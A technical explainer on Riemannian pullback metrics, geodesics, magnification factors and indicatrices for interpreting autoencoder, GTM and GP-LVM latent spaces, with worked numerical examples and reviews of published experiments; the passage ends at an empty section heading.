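# Riemannian metrics for visualising and interpreting autoencoder latent spaces

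## How a decoder defines distances in a latent space

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks trained to compress data and restore them. The encoder turns each data point, such as an image or the activity of thousands of genes in one cell, into a short list of numbers, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation of the original. Each list is a point in a low-dimensional latent space. If the lists have just two entries, the whole dataset fits on a flat scatter plot. People read such plots as maps, taking nearby dots to be similar cells or images and gaps to be real differences.

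A decoder can stretch some parts of a latent space plot and squeeze others, so an inch in one corner may correspond to a much larger change in the data than an inch in another. A Riemannian metric is a rule that assigns a length to every small step and may vary from place to place. The pullback metric defines the length of a small step on the plot as the size of the change it causes in the decoder's output. *Beyond Local Linearity* (2026) describes this metric as a standard tool for studying the latent spaces of generative models.

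### Autoencoders and the two-dimensional plot

Compression of this kind works because high-dimensional data often vary in only a few ways. *A Geometric Perspective on Autoencoders* (Lee, 2023) gives the example of pictures of a person turning their head from left to right. Each picture has 3 × 728 × 1280 numbers, about 2.8 million, but a single number, the angle of the head, is enough to tell the pictures apart. In the space of all possible pictures, these lie along a curve. A decoder with one latent number can trace that curve, and one with two traces a curved sheet.

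Training an ordinary autoencoder minimises the reconstruction error, which is the sum over all data points x of ‖x − f(g(x))‖², where g is the encoder and f is the decoder. Each term is the squared distance between a data point and its reconstruction. The relative positions of the latent points don't affect this error as long as the decoder produces the same reconstructions.

Most work on latent geometry uses the variational autoencoder (VAE). *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced this design, in which both networks output probability distributions. The encoder maps each data point to a Gaussian in latent space, with a centre and a width along each axis. The decoder maps a latent point z to a distribution over data. For real-valued data this is also a Gaussian, with a mean μ(z), the typical data point there, and a standard deviation σ(z), the expected scatter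 around it. The latent points as a whole should follow a fixed distribution called the prior, which is a round Gaussian centred on the origin. One term of the training objective rewards the decoder for giving high probability to the original data point when it starts from a latent point sampled from that data point's Gaussian. The other term penalises each data point's Gaussian for departing from the prior, which pulls these Gaussians towards the origin.

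Kingma and Welling visualised two-dimensional latent spaces by decoding a grid of latent points into images of handwritten digits and of a face. The digit images show how one digit gradually changes into another across the grid. A more common plot shows each data point as a dot at the mean of its encoded distribution, coloured by class.

In their review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) compare a low-dimensional picture of data to a microscope, because it shows unexpected clusters, outliers and processing errors at a glance and so suggests hypotheses to test by other means. They explain that such a picture easily misleads because people see nearby points as a group of similar things, and that impression is hard to shake off even when the distances on the page have no meaning.

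### Why distances on the plot are arbitrary

Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017) begin *Latent Space Oddity* with an example of how straight-line distances in a latent space can mislead. They trained a VAE on handwritten zeros and ones and marked three latent points. A and B belong to the same class, but A is far from the boundary between the classes and B is right beside it. C is just across the boundary, very close to B. In a straight line, B is closer to C than to A, but when distance is measured through the decoder, A and B are closer to each other than either is to C.

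Training an autoencoder does not determine its latent coordinates uniquely. Suppose h is any smooth and invertible relabelling of these coordinates. If we apply h after the encoder g and undo it before the decoder f, the reconstructions and their error stay the same, as Lee points out, although the plot may look entirely different. This change is called a reparametrisation. Lee compares choosing among reparametrisations to choosing a map projection. The Mercator projection keeps angles and distorts areas, while the Gall-Peters projection keeps areas and distorts shapes. Cartographers pick a projection for a purpose, but an autoencoder's layout is whatever its training run produced.

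The prior of a VAE fixes the overall shape of the latent cloud but not the distances between latent points. In *Only Bayes should learn a manifold*, Hauberg (2018) rotates each latent point about the origin by sin(πr) radians, where r is its distance from the origin. This changes many of the distances between points, but each point stays on its circle around the origin, where a round Gaussian has constant density, so the points still follow the same Gaussian. If the decoder first undoes the rotation, the model fits the data exactly as well as before.

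The distances, however, change a good deal. The swirl turns a point at radius 0.5 by one radian, about 57 degrees, and a point at radius 1.5 by the same angle in the opposite direction. If the two points start on the same ray from the origin, the distance between them grows from 1 to about 1.77. For other pairs, it shrinks from about 1.77 to 1. Hauberg concludes that distances in the latent space of a VAE are effectively arbitrary, and so are straight lines between points.

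Kingma and Welling's encoder can only produce Gaussian clouds whose axes line up with the coordinates, which they call a simplifying choice, and swirling a cloud makes it slightly non-Gaussian. The training objective of an actual VAE may therefore slightly favour one layout over another. This preference does not guarantee meaningful distances, and retraining suggests that it is weak in practice. In *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch several times on the same gene-activity data. The clusters looked similar each time, but their relative positions varied, and the average straight-line distances between cell types changed significantly from run to run.

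### The pullback metric

The decoder contains the information needed to repair this. Take a latent point z and a small step Δ away from it. The step changes the output from f(z) to f(z + Δ), and for small steps calculus gives

f(z + Δ) − f(z) ≈ JΔ,

where J, the Jacobian, is the table of the decoder's partial derivatives at z. It has a row for each data dimension and a column for each latent dimension. The squared length of the change in the output is then

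‖JΔ‖² = (JΔ)ᵀ(JΔ) = Δᵀ(JᵀJ)Δ.

The matrix in the middle, M = JᵀJ, is the pullback metric. For a two-dimensional plot it is a 2 × 2 matrix at every point, even if the data have thousands of dimensions. Hauberg divides it by the number of data dimensions, which shrinks every length by the same factor and so leaves relative lengths unchanged.

A decoder simple enough to work out by hand shows what the matrix does. Let

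f(a, b) = (a, b, a²).

Suppose there are two latent numbers, a and b, and three data numbers. The decoder bends the flat latent plane into a trough that is level along the line a = 0 and gets steeper further from it. The columns of the Jacobian J are (1, 0, 2a) and (0, 1, 0), and their dot products give the entries of the metric M, which is diagonal with entries 1 + 4a² and 1. A step in the b direction therefore keeps its length everywhere, while a step in the a direction keeps its length only at a = 0. At a = 1, a step in the a direction is stretched by a factor of √5, about 2.24. A step of 0.01 from there should change the output by 0.0224, and the exact change is 0.0225. The small difference arises because the metric treats the decoder as straight over the length of the step, and it vanishes as the step shrinks.

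This length depends on how we measure change in the data. JᵀJ uses ordinary straight-line distance in the data space. Lee writes the general form as JᵀHJ, where the matrix H stands for any chosen ambient metric, the measure of distance in the output space. If the third data number in the example were in millimetres, converting it to tenths of a millimetre would change the decoder to (a, b, 10a²) and raise the stretch at a = 1 from 2.24 to about 20. The pullback metric therefore still depends on the arbitrary choice of units for the data, even though it removes the arbitrariness of the latent coordinates.

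Relabelling the latent space doesn't change the length of a step under the metric M = JᵀJ, where J is the decoder's Jacobian. Under a relabelling h with Jacobian Hₕ, a latent step Δ becomes HₕΔ and J becomes JHₕ⁻¹. Their product is still JΔ, so the step has the same length as before. For example, if we stretch the horizontal axis of the decoder (a, b, a²) by writing u = 2a, the decoder becomes (u/2, b, u²/4) and the first entry of M changes from 1 + 4a² to (1 + u²)/4. Horizontal steps look twice as long on the page, but this entry is a quarter of its old value, so their lengths under M are unchanged.

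The decoder must be smooth, so Arvanitidis and colleagues recommend smooth activation functions (the simple nonlinear functions inside a network), such as tanh or softplus. Kinks in these functions make the metric M change abruptly between nearby points. The columns of the Jacobian J must also be linearly independent. Where they are not, moving along some latent direction does not change the output, so a step in that direction has length zero.

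### Geodesics

The length of a curve c(t) in latent space comes from adding up the lengths of small steps along it, which gives the integral of √(ċᵀMċ) over t, where ċ is the curve's velocity. In the example, the straight path from a = 0 to a = 1 with b fixed has length ∫√(1 + 4a²) da ≈ 1.48, compared with 1 on the plot. The straight-line distance between the decoded endpoints, (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1), is √2 ≈ 1.41. This is shorter because the straight line leaves the surface and passes through points the decoder cannot produce, while the metric measures along the surface.

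A geodesic is a locally shortest curve between two latent points under the metric, and the geodesic distance is the length of the shortest one. To find geodesics, people usually minimise the curve's energy, which is half the integral of ċᵀMċ, rather than its length. Hauberg explains that a curve's length doesn't depend on the speed at which it is travelled, so minimising length has many equivalent solutions, whereas minimising energy gives the one with constant speed.

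Geodesics generally look curved when plotted in latent coordinates. From (0, 0) to (1, 1) in the example, the straight line has length 1.798 and the geodesic 1.785. The geodesic covers more horizontal distance early, where the trough is nearly level, and has reached a ≈ 0.61 when b = 0.5. The trough is a bent sheet of paper, so it can be unrolled by replacing a with the distance along the curve. The resulting plot has no distortion, and every geodesic on it is a straight line. A sphere cannot be unrolled this way, which is why every flat map of the Earth distorts something, and a trained decoder's surface usually cannot be either.

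Reparametrisation does not change the length of any curve, so it does not change geodesic distances either. Syrota and colleagues use this to prove that, under stated conditions on the decoder, these distances do not depend on which of several equally good models is trained. *Differential geometry for generative modeling* (Hauberg, 2025) covers the underlying geometry at book length for readers without a background in it.

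### Magnification factor and indicatrix

Drawing geodesics for every pair of points would cover a plot in lines. Two summaries of M show the distortion everywhere at once.

The magnification factor, the square root of the determinant of M, measures how much the decoder enlarges a small patch of latent space. For the trough it equals √(1 + 4a²), so at a = 1 a tiny square decodes to a patch of surface with √5 ≈ 2.24 times the area. Adding up the magnification over a region gives the area of the surface that the region decodes to, which is 1.48 for the unit square between a = 0 and a = 1. Arvanitidis and colleagues use the magnification factor as background shading behind the latent points. *Geometric Autoencoders* (Nazari, Damrich and Hamprecht, 2023) plots its square, under the name "generalized Jacobian determinant", which would be 5 at a = 1. A reader who compares numbers between papers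 should therefore check which quantity a colour bar shows.

An indicatrix is the set of latent steps from a point that have length one under the metric there, and a plot shows it as an ellipse around the point. The metric is accurate only for small steps, so in practice plots show a scaled-down copy. Nazari and colleagues compute the indicatrix by dividing vectors in many directions around the point by their lengths under M. In the example, the indicatrix at a = 0 is a circle of radius 1. At a = 1 it is an ellipse with a horizontal half-axis of 1/√5, about 0.45, and a vertical half-axis of 1, because a sideways step of 0.45 already changes the output by one unit. A small ellipse therefore marks high magnification, which readers easily get backwards. Cartographers have long drawn such ellipses, called Tissot's indicatrix, on world maps for the same purpose.

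| Position a | Magnification factor | Half-axes of the indicatrix (a, b) | Length of the path from 0 to a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71, 1 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 2.24 | 0.45, 1 | 1.48 |
| 2 | 4.12 | 0.24, 1 | 4.65 |

It follows from the table that points on a shaded map look closer together than their data are where magnification is high, and further apart where it is low. Points at a = 0, 0.5 and 1 are evenly spaced on the plot, but the first gap has length 0.57 in the data and the second 0.91. In a real plot, a tight cluster in a region of high magnification may hold as much variety as a spread-out one elsewhere, and a strip of high magnification between two neighbouring clusters suggests that they differ more than the narrow gap implies.

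Readers can compare the shading of different regions on the same plot, but its absolute level means little because it changes with the scale of the latent coordinates. Under the coordinate u = 2a, the magnification at the same place in the trough falls from 2.24 to 1.12, although no length or area in the data has changed. The shading also doesn't show direction. The strip around a = 1 is strongly shaded, but moving up or down within it changes the output no more than the same movement at a = 0. A decoder could even stretch one direction fivefold and squeeze the other to a fifth, and the magnification factor would be 1, the same as with no distortion. The indicatrix would show this distortion as a long thin ellipse, so it is useful to draw both.

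### Plots that have no decoder

Many of the two-dimensional plots in scientific papers come from t-SNE or UMAP, which arrange points so that neighbours in the data stay neighbours in the plot. Both algorithms optimise the positions directly. In their usual form they learn no function from the plot back to the data, so there is no Jacobian from which to compute a metric. Hauberg notes that such an embedding describes the data only at the plotted points. The white space between two clusters does not correspond to any data, so the length of a path across it is undefined.

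In their review, de Bodt and colleagues also warn that distances between clusters in such plots do not indicate distances between the clusters in the data. They recommend removing tick marks from the axes because ticks encourage readers to measure distances. One can still check a t-SNE plot locally, for example by counting how many of each point's ten nearest neighbours in the data are also among its ten nearest in the plot. In the review's comparisons, t-SNE did best on this local test, while linear projections and methods designed to preserve all distances kept the overall arrangement more accurately.

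The obstacle to drawing indicatrices on a UMAP plot is the missing decoder, not the layout. In parametric UMAP, a network learns the mapping, and it can be trained together with a decoder as an autoencoder. Nazari and colleagues did this and could then draw indicatrices on a UMAP-style plot as they would for any other autoencoder.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

So far the decoder has been a fixed function with one output for each latent point. In practice, its output is uncertain in two ways that need different remedies.

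Noise uncertainty, also called aleatoric uncertainty, is the spread in the data that the decoder predicts at a latent point. Suppose the third number in the trough example comes from an imprecise instrument, so repeated measurements at a = 0.5 scatter around 0.25. More measurements give better estimates of the average and the amount of scatter, but they do not reduce the scatter. In a VAE, σ(z) estimates this spread.

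Model uncertainty (also called epistemic) is doubt about which decoder is right, and it is greatest where there are few data. Suppose all the data in the example lie between a = 0 and a = 1. The decoder (a, b, a²) fits them, but so does one that follows a² up to a = 1 and then continues in a straight line at the same slope. At a = 3, the first has a magnification factor of 6.1 and the second 2.24. Calculations on a single decoder cannot show that its figure at a = 3 is a guess. Lee notes that, in general, infinitely many surfaces pass through any finite set of points. New data at a = 3 would settle the question. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty in classifiers, separates them on this basis, since model uncertainty, unlike noise uncertainty, should shrink as observations accumulate. *Decoder ensembling for learned latent geometries* (2024) estimates model uncertainty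 by training several decoders and comparing them.

The border between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) argues that scatter treated as irreducible in one model may become structure in a richer one. For example, if the scatter at a = 0.5 came from changes in room temperature that nobody recorded, a third latent number could account for it. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and criticises the popular practice of treating the two kinds as parts that add up to a total. Among other things, it disputes the claim that model uncertainty rises with distance from the training data while noise uncertainty stays constant.

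The network that produces σ(z) in a VAE is trained only where there are data. Arvanitidis and colleagues plotted its output over a whole latent space and found that values away from the data were sometimes high and sometimes low, regardless of how reliable the decoder was there. σ(z) therefore can't be used to measure model uncertainty in those regions. Maps based on the metric JᵀJ of a single decoder have the same weakness, because the metric's values look as precise in regions without data as in the middle of a cluster.

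## Magnification maps and the first uncertain metrics, 1997 to 2014

Magnification factors came to data analysis from neuroscience, where they relate the density of sensors in the eye or skin to the density of the brain cells that serve them. *Magnification Factors for the SOM and GTM Algorithms* (Bishop, Svensén and Williams, 1997) applied the idea to two older methods for drawing two-dimensional maps, the self-organising map (SOM) and the generative topographic mapping (GTM). Both supply a function from the map back to the data, so a pullback metric exists even though neither is an autoencoder.

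### Two maps with a decoder

A SOM is a grid of nodes on the page, each with a reference vector in the data space. The batch version of the algorithm assigns every data point to the node with the nearest reference vector. It then moves each reference vector to a weighted average of all the data, giving the most weight to points assigned to nearby nodes on the grid. The two steps repeat while the neighbourhood shrinks, and neighbouring nodes end up with similar reference vectors.

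This defines the map only at the nodes. In 1993 Ultsch had shaded SOMs by the distance between neighbouring reference vectors, a display now known as the U-matrix, which gives a coarse picture of the stretching. The SOM library *torchsom* (2025) still includes it as a way to reveal cluster boundaries. Bishop and colleagues applied the averaging rule between the nodes as well, which gives a smooth function from the page to the data space and therefore a Jacobian.

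The GTM maps a latent point x into the data space with the smooth function y(x) = Wφ(x), where φ is a fixed list of bump functions spread over the latent space and W is a matrix of learned weights. The function sends each point of a fine, regular lattice in the latent space to the centre of a round Gaussian in the data space. All the Gaussians have the same width and weight. Training adjusts W and the width until the Gaussians together give the data high probability. To plot a data point, one puts a dot at the average position of the lattice points, weighting each by the probability that it produced the data point.

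The Jacobian of the GTM is the weight matrix W times the derivatives of the basis functions, so the metric and its magnification factor can be calculated from a formula at every point in the latent space. Bishop and colleagues shaded the latent plot by magnification factor and drew ellipses to show the direction of stretching. The half-axes of each ellipse are the square roots of the metric's eigenvalues, so a large ellipse marks high magnification, where an indicatrix would be small.

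### Why a dark band was read as a gap

Both methods tend to hide clusters. Training moves the surface towards the data, so most of the page represents regions with plenty of data, and the empty space between clusters gets a thin strip. In the companion paper, *Magnification Factors for the GTM Algorithm*, Bishop, Svensén and Williams drew 400 points from two well-separated Gaussians in the plane and trained a GTM on them. The points looked nearly uniform on the GTM's page, but a dark band of high magnification ran across the middle, where the surface crossed the sparse region between the two groups.

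A dark band on a GTM's map marks a gap in the data because every lattice point carries the same weight. Where the magnification factor is 4, the same number of lattice points covers four times as much surface as where it is 1, so their Gaussian clouds are packed a quarter as densely. The model can represent a sparse region only by stretching the surface there. An ordinary autoencoder has no uniform lattice, so a dark band on its map is not direct evidence of how many data points lie there.

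The second test used measurements of rock crabs from two species, one blue and one orange, with 50 males and 50 females of each. Preserved specimens lose their colour, so biologists wanted to tell the species apart by shape. Bishop and colleagues rescaled each crab's five length measurements to a common mean to remove differences in overall size. In both the SOM and GTM plots, the species formed two clusters with a strongly stretched region between them, and males and females separated partly within each cluster.

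Both datasets are small and their groups were known beforehand, so they show that the band appears where a gap exists, but not how often it appears without one. The height of the band is also less certain than the shading suggests. Where data are sparse, as they are in the band and at the edges of the map, the shape of the surface depends largely on the width of the bump functions, which the user chooses. GTM cannot indicate this uncertainty because it learns a single W and assumes the same amount of noise everywhere.

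### A distribution over decoders

The Gaussian process latent variable model (GP-LVM), which Neil Lawrence introduced in 2003, replaces GTM's single function with a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A kernel determines how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated. Each data dimension has its own Gaussian process over the latent space. The GP-LVM averages over the functions and optimises the latent positions, the reverse of GTM. The fitted model gives a mean output at every latent point and a variance that grows with distance from the data. This variance is model uncertainty in the sense of the previous section.

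The metric for this model comes from Tosi, Hauberg and colleagues (2014), in *Metrics for Probabilistic Geometries*. A slope is the limit of a difference between two function values divided by the distance between their inputs. The values are jointly Gaussian, so the slope is Gaussian too, and so is the whole Jacobian J. Each of its D rows, one per data dimension, has its own mean, and all of them share one covariance matrix Σ. The metric JᵀJ is therefore random, with expectation

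E[JᵀJ] = E[J]ᵀE[J] + DΣ.

The first term is the pullback metric of the average decoder. The second grows with the uncertainty about the decoder's slopes.

The formula is simple to derive for one latent dimension, where the Jacobian is a column of D slopes sⱼ, each Gaussian with mean mⱼ and variance v. The metric is the sum of the squared slopes, Σⱼsⱼ². The mean of a squared Gaussian variable is its squared mean plus its variance, here mⱼ² + v, so the expected metric is Σⱼmⱼ² + Dv.

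Take three data dimensions and two data points. The first point sits at latent position −0.5 and has data values (−0.5, 0, 0), and the second sits at 0.5 and has (0.5, 0, 0). Let the kernel be exp(−(x − x′)²/2), with no noise. The standard formulas for Gaussian processes then give these values:

| Latent position x | Mean slope of the first data dimension | Slope variance v | Metric of the mean | Expected metric |
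|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.12 | 0.01 | 1.26 | 1.29 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.003 | 2.19 |
| 2 | −0.48 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 2.35 |
| 4 | −0.01 | 1.00 | 0.0001 | 3.00 |

Between the two data points the slope is almost certain and the two metrics nearly agree. At x = 4 the average function has flattened out because the model returns to its prior mean of zero. Under the metric of the mean, a step of one unit there is only about 0.01 long, so a path could cross the empty region while adding almost no length. Hauberg calls such regions "teleports". Under the expected metric the same step has length √3, about 1.73.

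Far from the data, the slope variance cannot exceed its prior value, which the kernel sets, so the expected metric levels off at 3 in this example. If the first data value had run from −1 to 1, the expected metric at x = 0 would be 5.06, and a step through empty space would be shorter than one between the data points. Hauberg notes that geodesics avoid empty regions only if the limit is high enough, and that densely sampled data often lead to a fitted kernel with a high limit.

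He tested this on noisy points from a circle, embedded in 1,000 dimensions. A smooth regression without uncertainty, whose fitted function equals the Gaussian process mean, gave shortest paths that veered away from the data. With the uncertainty term included, the paths approximately followed the circle.

High magnification now has two possible causes. At x = 0 the metric is 1.29 because the data change there, and at x = 4 it is 3 because it is uncertain how the data change there. Tosi and colleagues shade their maps by the square root of the expected metric's determinant, so both places appear as the same kind of dark patch. Since the formula adds the two terms, they are easy to plot separately, and a reader looking for clusters would learn more from the term for change in the data.

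### How far the metric strays from its average

A single expected metric is a fair summary only if the random metric is usually close to it. Tosi and colleagues state that the metric concentrates around its mean when the data have many more dimensions than the latent space, and Hauberg supplies the calculation. With one latent dimension, a squared slope has variance 4mⱼ²v + 2v², so the metric has variance 4vΣⱼmⱼ² + 2Dv². At x = 4, where the mean slopes are practically zero, D = 3 and v = 1 give a variance of 6. The standard deviation is therefore 2.45 around an average of 3, or 82 per cent. For an image with 784 pixels, the same slope variance and mean slopes still near zero, the average is 784 and the standard deviation 39.6, or 5 per cent. The ratio of standard deviation to average never exceeds √(2/D).

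Hauberg's statement that the variance itself goes to zero depends on dividing the metric by D. This keeps the average finite as dimensions are added and makes the variance shrink in proportion to 1/D. Without the division, both the average and the variance grow with D. The ratio of standard deviation to average is the same either way, so the practical conclusion doesn't depend on the division.

The calculation assumes that the data dimensions are independent given the latent position, but neighbouring pixels and co-regulated genes tend to vary together. If 784 pixels varied as 20 independent blocks of similar size, the ratio far from the data would be about 32 per cent. The calculation also treats the latent positions and the kernel as known, although the GP-LVM estimates both from the same data.

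Tosi and colleagues themselves warn that looking only at the expected metric may be misleading. Hauberg shows, however, that geodesics under this metric minimise the expected energy, which balances a short expected length against a low variance along the path.

### What the first experiments tested

All three experiments in the 2014 paper compared the straight line between two latent points with the geodesic under the expected metric. The first used 200 images of a single handwritten digit rotated through a full turn, and their latent points formed a ring. The geodesic followed the ring, while the straight line cut across the empty middle. Images decoded along the straight line were poor because, far from the data, the model returns something close to the average of the whole dataset.

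The second used 72 photographs of a rubber duck on a turntable, taken five degrees apart. Tosi and colleagues decoded 50 images along each path and measured how far each was from its nearest training photograph. The straight line had large errors away from the endpoints, while the geodesic's errors were comparable to the model's average error on its training images. This measure somewhat favours the geodesic, since any path that stays close to the training points will decode to images close to the training images.

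The third test used motion capture of a person doing jumping jacks, with each pose recorded as 3D joint positions. A real forearm keeps its length, but nothing in the model enforces this, which makes the test harder to pass by construction than the first two. Along the straight line, the decoded forearm changed length drastically, and the figure bent its knees and pulled in its arms in ways that did not occur in the recording. Along the geodesic, the forearm stayed close to its true length.

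The evidence is still narrow, because each dataset is a single repeating movement, for which a ring is the right shape, and the comparison uses only one pair of endpoints per dataset. Fitting a basic GP-LVM also requires inverting a matrix with a row for every data point, which becomes slow for large datasets.

### The line after 2014

Magnification maps reached autoencoders by a separate route. Gianniotis, Kügler and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Coupled Autoencoder for Time Series Visualisation*, summarised each time series by the output weights of a small recurrent network trained to predict it, then compressed those weights to two numbers with an autoencoder. Each point on the plot stands for a prediction model. Their metric measures how well the data distinguish neighbouring models, and they shade the plot by the metric's largest eigenvalue instead of the usual magnification factor.

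Gianniotis and colleagues also checked what the shading suggested, which few of these papers do. Three classes of artificial series, of orders 10, 20 and 30, appeared equally far apart on the page, but bright shading near order 20 suggested that this class was much further from the other two. They generated 200 new series per class, trained predictors on one class and tested them on the others. Mean squared errors were 30 to 37 between orders 10 and 30, and about 2,000 or more for any move to or from order 20, which is consistent with the map. On another dataset, of texts in three languages reduced to vowels and consonants, bright shading filled the empty corners of the page. The paper calls this an artefact, because the model had seen no data there. The autoencoder had no uncertainty term, so readers could identify the bright areas to ignore only by their lack of dots.

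Later papers built on the GP-LVM metric. *Intrinsic Gaussian Process on Unknown Manifolds with Probabilistic Metrics* (2023) uses it for regression, simulating random paths that slow down where the decoder is uncertain. To set an explicit boundary, it moves the latent points a set distance in random directions, finds the largest decoder variance at the moved points, and treats any location with a higher variance as outside the data. *Atlas Gaussian processes on restricted domains and point clouds* (2025) gives each of several overlapping maps its own expected metric and includes a test on a torus.

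*On Probabilistic Pullback Metrics for Latent Hyperbolic Manifolds* (Augenstein, Jaquier and colleagues, 2024) extends the metric to hyperbolic latent space, which suits hierarchical data because its volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre, as the number of branches does in a tree. The expected metric keeps its form, except for an added projection of the Jacobian onto directions that stay within the space. On the usual disc-shaped plot, the magnification is low near the data and rises without limit towards the rim, even where the decoder's contribution levels off.

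They compared two paths in each latent space. One was the ordinary geodesic, which ignores the decoder, and the other was the geodesic under the expected pullback metric. For each they recorded the average uncertainty of the model's predictions along the path, here multiplied by 100:

| Data | Latent space | Ordinary geodesic | Pullback geodesic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | flat, 2D | 9.10 | 7.95 |
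| Handwritten digits | hyperbolic, 2D | 7.31 | 5.14 |
| Robot designs | flat, 2D | 3.16 | 2.55 |
| Robot designs | hyperbolic, 2D | 4.14 | 0.97 |
| Hand grasps | flat, 2D | 5.24 | 0.04 |
| Hand grasps | hyperbolic, 2D | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Hand grasps | flat, 3D | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Hand grasps | hyperbolic, 3D | 1.29 | 0.03 |

The pullback geodesic had the lower average in every row, but the spread is wide. For digits in the flat space, the standard deviations are 4.28 and 3.47, several times the difference between the averages. The method also favours low uncertainty by design, because the length it minimises includes the uncertainty of the slopes. The table therefore confirms that the optimisation works, but not that a hand would make the decoded grasps.

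For hand grasps, the hyperbolic and flat spaces tie in two dimensions and the flat one does better in three, so the evidence is weaker than the paper's conclusion that hyperbolic pullback geodesics outperform flat ones. The hyperbolic space is consistently better at preserving the hierarchy of robot designs and grasp types. *Taxonomy-aware Dynamic Motion Generation on Hyperbolic Manifolds* (2025) has since used hyperbolic pullback geodesics to generate new hand motions.

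Augenstein and colleagues also report that the method helps less when the data fall into separate clusters, since no low-uncertainty route then joins them. Their path from a handwritten 3 to a 6 bent towards a cluster of 9s because the model had data there. The decoded images were less blurry than those along the ordinary geodesic, but the path is not a natural sequence from 3 to 6.

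## Metrics from a deep decoder's average output, 2017

The GP-LVM provided a metric with uncertainty but scaled badly to large datasets. Neural-network decoders can handle hundreds of thousands of images, and around the end of 2017 three groups independently applied the pullback metric to them. *Metrics for Deep Generative Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) and *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (Shao, Kumar and Fletcher, 2017) used only the decoder's mean output, μ(z), which treats a VAE as an ordinary autoencoder with a fixed function f. The third group, Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg, also included the decoder's predicted spread.

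Chen and colleagues explain that plots from VAEs need the correction because training pushes the encoded data to fill the prior without gaps, so groups that are far apart in the data can end up side by side in the latent space. The decoder's output then has to change quickly at the border between them, which makes the magnification factor high there. Dark bands on a VAE's map therefore mean roughly what they did for the GTM, although in a trained VAE the encoded data match the prior only approximately.

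### From a curve to a distance

Shao and colleagues represent a curve as a chain of latent points z₀, z₁, …, z_T. The two ends are the points whose distance we want, and the others start out evenly spaced on the straight line between them. The algorithm decodes every point and adds up the squared differences between neighbouring outputs:

E = (T/2) Σᵢ ‖f(zᵢ₊₁) − f(zᵢ)‖².

This is the curve's energy in discrete form. Gradient descent moves the interior points to reduce E while the endpoints stay fixed. When the points stop moving, the sum of the unsquared differences gives the curve's length.

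The gradient for an interior point is

−T Jᵀ(f(zᵢ₊₁) − 2f(zᵢ) + f(zᵢ₋₁)).

The bracket is twice the vector from the decoded point to the midpoint of its two neighbours. Multiplying by Jᵀ discards any part of this vector that is perpendicular to the decoder's surface, so each decoded point moves along the surface towards the midpoint of its neighbours.

A chain with one interior point shows this in the trough decoder (a, b, a²). On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the middle point is (0.5, 0.5), the two steps are 0.75 and 1.03 long in data space, and E is 1.625. E is lowest, at 1.555, when the middle point moves to a ≈ 0.63 with b still at 0.5. The steps are then 0.90 and 0.87 long, with a total length of 1.763. The true geodesic passes through a ≈ 0.61 and has length 1.785. The chain is slightly shorter because its straight steps cut under the bend, and the difference shrinks as points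 are added.

The older way to find a geodesic is to solve a differential equation, which requires the inverse of M and the second derivatives of the decoder. *Fast and Robust Shortest Paths on Manifolds Learned from Data* (Arvanitidis, Hauberg and colleagues, 2019) showed that standard solvers struggle with this equation. On three artificial datasets, with a metric computed directly from the data points, Matlab's solver failed on almost half of the problems. For one pair of points in a small VAE, three solvers returned curves of length 2.52, 3.30 and 3.65. The two longer curves are not the shortest path, but a reader who sees only one solver's answer cannot tell. Minimising the discrete energy can also get stuck in a longer curve, but it remains the common method, and *Curveball Steering* (2026) uses it.

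### Why the activation functions must be smooth

Chen and colleagues represent the curve differently, with a small neural network that takes a time t between 0 and 1 and returns a latent point. They shift and rescale its output so that the curve starts and ends at the required points. They minimise the length rather than the energy, and estimate it by averaging the speed √(ċᵀJᵀJċ) at 500 points along the curve. The optimisation tended to get stuck, so they first fitted the network to several random curves and continued from the best one.

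The speed contains the Jacobian J, so improving the curve requires the derivative of J. This rules out ReLU, an activation function that returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. The Jacobian of a ReLU decoder is constant within each of many small patches and jumps between them, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and can't show an optimiser where the decoder stretches more. Chen and colleagues therefore built their decoders from sigmoid, tanh and softplus units.

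Shao and colleagues compute their energy from differences between decoded points, so its gradient needs only first derivatives of the decoder. They could therefore use ELU, a relative of ReLU whose slope is continuous. They also require every weight matrix in the decoder to have full rank, which has to be checked after training. Even if the matrices meet this condition, the decoded surface may intersect itself.

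### What the Jacobian costs

For a decoder that turns 32 latent numbers into a colour image of 64 × 64 pixels, J has 12,288 rows and 32 columns. Computing it exactly by backpropagation takes one backward pass for every output, as *PepCompass* (2025) points out. Nudging each latent coordinate in turn and measuring the change in the output approximates J with one decoding per latent dimension plus one for the starting point, or 33 decodings here. A two-dimensional latent space needs only three, so shading a grid of 100 × 100 points takes 30,000 decodings.

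*Enforcing Latent Euclidean Geometry in Single-Cell VAEs for Manifold Interpolation* (2025) obtains the same columns without the approximation. It uses an automatic-differentiation routine that runs once per latent axis, but each pass takes more computation as the decoder grows. *Learning Directional Randers Geometry for Latent-Space Exploration* (2026) found that such routines take too much computation for anything beyond toy networks, and nudged the coordinates instead.

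Shao and colleagues replaced Jᵀ in their gradient with the Jacobian of the encoder, which is faster to compute. They state that the modified descent stops at the same curve as the original. This holds only if the encoder exactly undoes the decoder and ignores any change perpendicular to the decoder's surface, and training doesn't guarantee either condition. The shortcut is also less necessary than it seems, because automatic differentiation can multiply a vector by Jᵀ in one backward pass without building J.

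To find distances between many pairs of points, one can do most of the computation in advance by building a graph. In *Fast Approximate Geodesics for Deep Generative Models*, Chen, Ferroni and colleagues (2018) linked each of 1,000 encoded images to its four nearest neighbours, measured each link under the metric and searched the graph for the shortest route. A search took 0.09 seconds on average, and the time did not grow with the latent dimension. The routes can turn only at encoded data points, which keeps them close to the data, but Hauberg doubts that such curves are geodesics under any metric.

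### Shading and equidistance lines

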